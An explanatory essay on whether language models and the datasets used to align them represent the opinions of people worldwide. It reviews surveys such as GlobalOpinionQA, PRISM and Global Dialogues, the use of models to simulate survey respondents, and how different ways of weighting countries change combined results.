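Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 multiple-choice questions to an Anthropic model. The questions and answers, which they call GlobalOpinionQA, come from Pew's international surveys (2,203 questions) and the World Values Survey (353), a long-running academic study of people's beliefs. They compared the probabilities the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, averaged over all questions.

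The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The feedback it was trained on came mainly from North Americans. Its principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the US, but they evidently weren't enough to prevent this skew.

When Durmus and colleagues asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers moved toward that country's but often exaggerated them. Answering as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of Russians. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

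Durmus and colleagues took their human data from existing surveys, which interview many people face to face, so the data are as good as those surveys. The weakness is the questions, which are about subjects such as democracy, marriage and immigration. A model can match Kenyans' views on democracy and still answer a Kenyan's medical question in a way that person dislikes.

Later studies found the same Western resemblance in other models but explain it differently. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answers from five of OpenAI's GPT models most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries. The usual explanation is that the models learned from mostly Western text, but *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) finds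 the same pattern in American, European and Chinese models, including one trained for Arabic. It suggests that the test, ten questions asked in English, produces much of the pattern.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study for Meta, provides evidence that the bias isn't only a product of the questionnaire. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with a loss. Some answers were traditional or religious, others were secular, and some put personal freedom ahead of security. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely across these values.

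Nearly all the English answers from the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested were secular and favored self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so language mattered, unlike in the 2023 study. Another model classified the answers with 80% to 91% accuracy, so classification errors could not have produced such a one-sided result.

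YouGov matched its samples to each country's population by age, gender, education and region, but it recruits from online panels. In India, it will have missed most people who are offline. Those people are probably more traditional than the Indians who took part, so the models may be even further from the Indian public than the study found.

### Who has been asked what they want?

Besides PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, the main projects are Huang, Liao and colleagues' *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. Anthropic has also run interviews, but only people who already use Claude could take part.

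| Project | People | Where they lived | Recruitment | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 38 countries, 48% in the US or UK | Prolific, a website for paid research; fluent English required | Nobody living in India, Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | United States | Survey company; only people familiar with generative AI | Everyone outside the US |
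| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Data-labeling platform, paid by the hour | Africa and Southeast Asia |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 | 19 countries, a third in the US | Participants had to read English | People who don't read English |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 per round | 50 to 70 countries | Prolific | Rural people |

PRISM has the widest range of birthplaces, 75 countries, partly because some participants had emigrated. Every African on Prolific who met PRISM's screening rules lived in South Africa. Only 31 participants (2%) were Muslim, compared with about a quarter of the world's population. Participants rated answers from 21 models in live conversations, and the rankings differed by region. One small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa than overall. This could be chance,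 because only 118 participants were born there, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people ranked the models very differently.

Collective Constitutional AI turned public input into training rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements. Huang and colleagues built a constitution from the statements with the broadest support, trained a model on it, and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in mathematics and language. This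 shows that a developer can use public input without making a model less capable, although all the input in this study came from Americans.

**Community Alignment** addresses a problem that recruiting more raters can't solve, which is that raters can't express what they want if a model offers them only similar answers. Only 15% of typical sets of four answers from one model included a traditional answer. The share rose to 60% when Zhang and colleagues told the model to write four answers representing diverse values. Training on such sets also taught models preferences that they hadn't learned from ordinary data. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Such pay in Brazil or India would attract highly qualified people, so these raters probably represent their countries less well than YouGov's respondents do.

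OpenAI asked participants, including some in India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa, to rank four answers to each prompt. It then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time, so 80% is good but not close to perfect. Disagreements were concentrated on political and sexual content and on criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI changed some of the Model Spec's wording as a result and set other proposals aside. The 80% figure is for the whole group, so the few Kenyans and Indians could have disagreed much more often without noticeably changing it.

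**Global Dialogues** runs a new round every two months. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* calls the participants "a representative sample of the globe". The project's own data don't support this. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how well seven rounds matched the world's population. The index is

1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

where p is a group's share of the sample and q its share of the population. A score of 0.6 means that 40% of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the population. The rounds averaged 0.60 for country alone and 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, when a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could reach 0.79. After weighting, a round of about 1,000 people was worth only 189. For combinations of country and urban or rural residence it was worth about 96, because there were so few rural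 participants.

The answers also show that people who don't use AI are underrepresented. Two-thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month. Two-thirds of the world's adults would be nearly 4 billion people, several times the number who use AI each week. Most of the published findings are about trust and expectations, which are also attitudes. Because the data are meant to guide model development, the gaps in the sample are more serious than they would be in an ordinary opinion poll.

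### Can models stand in for people nobody asked?

Some researchers ask a language model to answer survey questions as, say, a 40-year-old Nigerian farmer would. This method, called silicon sampling, is much cheaper than sending interviewers to villages, but so far it seems least accurate in the places where it would be most useful. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Qu and Wang in which ChatGPT simulated public opinion well in rich, English-speaking countries, especially the US, and poorly in the Global South.

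Newer work finds problems even with good data. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared two models with survey answers from 30 European countries. Changing the answer format could reverse a model's ranking of the countries. Averaging the results of neighboring countries predicted a country's opinions better than the models did. Averaging neighbors would be riskier in Southeast Asia, where polls suggest that worry about AI is far higher in the Philippines than in Thailand.

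*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) finds that a simulated sample can reproduce the overall pattern of answers while misrepresenting individual respondents. It warns that this could reinforce stereotypes of some groups. Errors may also be larger for minorities. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore in which simulated answers were much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44 than for some other groups.

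Researchers need real survey answers to check the ones that models simulate. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, describes using Global Dialogues data to test how well models predict the views of particular groups. A model could do well on that test and still be wrong about rural Indians, because hardly any of them took part. The real answers can also be old. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four recent models with World Values Survey answers from India, Kenya, Mexico and other countries, but people gave those answers between 2017 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released.

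Using a language model to simulate survey answers has a further weakness when the survey is about attitudes to AI. The model's training data includes many articles that call Indians optimistic about AI, often based on online panels. If the model repeats this claim, a researcher may mistake the repetition for independent evidence.

### How much do the weights matter?

If a developer combined Pew's 2025 results on concern about AI in the United States, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria into one number, the result would depend heavily on how much each country counted. The table shows each country's weight, in percent, under four methods. The adult populations are approximately 270 million in the US, 1 billion in India, 200 million in Indonesia, 160 million in Brazil and 120 million in Nigeria.

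| | Mainly concerned | Equal weights | Adult population | Square root of population | PRISM, by birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 20 | 15 | 19 | 91 |
| India | 19 | 20 | 57 | 37 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 20 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| Brazil | 48 | 20 | 9 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| **Combined result** | | **35** | **28** | **32** | **48** |

Weighting the five countries equally gives (50 + 19 + 32 + 48 + 24) / 5 ≈ 35%. Weighting by adult population gives 28%, because more than half of the adults are Indian. The PRISM column weights each country by the number of participants born there (338 in the US, 19 in Nigeria, 9 in India, 3 in Indonesia and 1 in Brazil), which gives 48%, almost the American figure of 50%. Weighting by country of residence would give exactly the American figure, because no PRISM participants lived in the other four countries.

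Kirk and colleagues deliberately included so many Americans to get a sample that matched the US census, and they warn that this skews the whole dataset toward the West. Pooling everyone and calling the result a global preference would be a mistake. The example also assumes that PRISM's participants think like other people from their home countries, which is unlikely for nine Indian-born people who were fluent in English and lived abroad.

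Hadfield weights each person equally by default but notes that others might weight countries by their AI capability or influence on regulation. He also proposes weighting by the square root of population, which gives small groups more influence, though still less than large ones, and produces 32% here. Each method reflects a view about fairness, and survey data can't determine which is right.

The population-weighted figure of 28% in effect counts the 26% of Indians who didn't answer as unconcerned. Excluding people who didn't answer in each country raises it to 33%. This 5-point change is nearly as large as the 7-point difference between weighting countries equally and weighting them by population.

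### Objections to averaging

Even a fair average can serve minorities badly. Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting different groups of Americans choose a model for everyone. When 100 white people chose, the average rating across the whole population was higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but people who weren't white were worse off. Weighting by population could also disadvantage minorities. India's roughly 200 million Muslims outnumber Brazil's adults, but a national average would give their views little weight wherever they differed from the majority's. No single model would satisfy everyone either, since the most popular one in the American sample was people's first choice at most 45% of the time.

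*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues anticipated this and ranked statements by "group-aware consensus". Software sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and each statement's score is the product of the shares who agree in each group. Suppose one group has 70% of the participants and the other 30%, and 95% of the first but only 20% of the second agree with a statement. Overall, 72.5% agree, but the score is

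0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

which is far below the cutoff of about 0.72 that Huang and colleagues used. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

This method protects only the groups that the software finds, and it found two among the Americans. A minority of 5% scattered across both would have little influence. The cutoff would also be too strict for a consultation across many countries. With ten groups, a statement that 90% of every group supported would score 0.90^10 ≈ 0.35 and fail. Contested questions often matter most to minorities, but the method leaves them out of the constitution, so the company's staff decide them.

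Another objection is that many people know too little about AI to have a preference about how it behaves. Huang and colleagues screened out Americans who were unfamiliar with generative AI after trial runs without the filter produced poor data. The same filter in India would exclude more than half of adults, most of them poorer and less educated. Huang and colleagues suggest spending more time explaining the technology in such places, much as deliberative polls brief people on proposed laws. Interviewers could also show people two chatbot answers to a question about something familiar, such as a sick child or a failing crop, and ask which is better. People can judge that without knowing what AI is, though they may not notice if the better-written answer is wrong.

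*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) questions the assumption that surveys can capture diverse perspectives and their cultural context. Its examples of projects that rely on this assumption include the Collective Intelligence Project's work and Google's surveys. A question written in California may leave out the answer a respondent in Lagos would have given. Letting participants propose their own statements, as Huang and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

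The strongest case against following average opinion concerns rights. One GlobalOpinionQA question asks whether men make better business executives than women. In some countries many people agree, but a model that matched their opinion would discourage women who asked it for career advice. Matching public opinion is therefore a poor goal on such questions, even with a perfect sample. Developers can instead keep some principles fixed whatever a consultation finds, as Anthropic partly does by drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. India and most Latin American countries voted for the Declaration when the United Nations adopted it in 1948. Critics can object that most of Africa was then under colonial rule, but African states drew on the Declaration for their own human rights charter in 1981.

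### Alternatives to a single average

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to write rules based on points of agreement between people who usually disagree. A language model drafts the rules, experts and the public revise them, and the public votes on the final version. The vote lets people reject a rule that misrepresents what they said, a chance OpenAI's participants did not have. But people who couldn't join online would have no say at any stage.

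Others propose training for the group that a model serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues estimate separate preferences for different groups of raters and train the model to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. This protects minorities better than training for average satisfaction does, but only if they are among the raters, because the method can't identify a group as worst served without data on its preferences.

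Developers could also let models behave differently for different users. OpenAI mentions the possibility of several defaults, each reflecting different values. Separate defaults for each country would still fit many people badly, because Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within all five countries they studied. Letting individuals adjust their own chatbot avoids this problem, but many people never change a default, and some choices affect other people, such as asking for help spreading rumors about a neighbor.

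None of these methods obliges a company to act on what people say. OpenAI decided internally which of the public's proposals to adopt, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not give their participants any power over the models people use. If a representative sample of Nigerians agreed on how chatbots should answer medical questions, their agreement would change little unless developers chose to follow it or Nigeria's regulators required them to.
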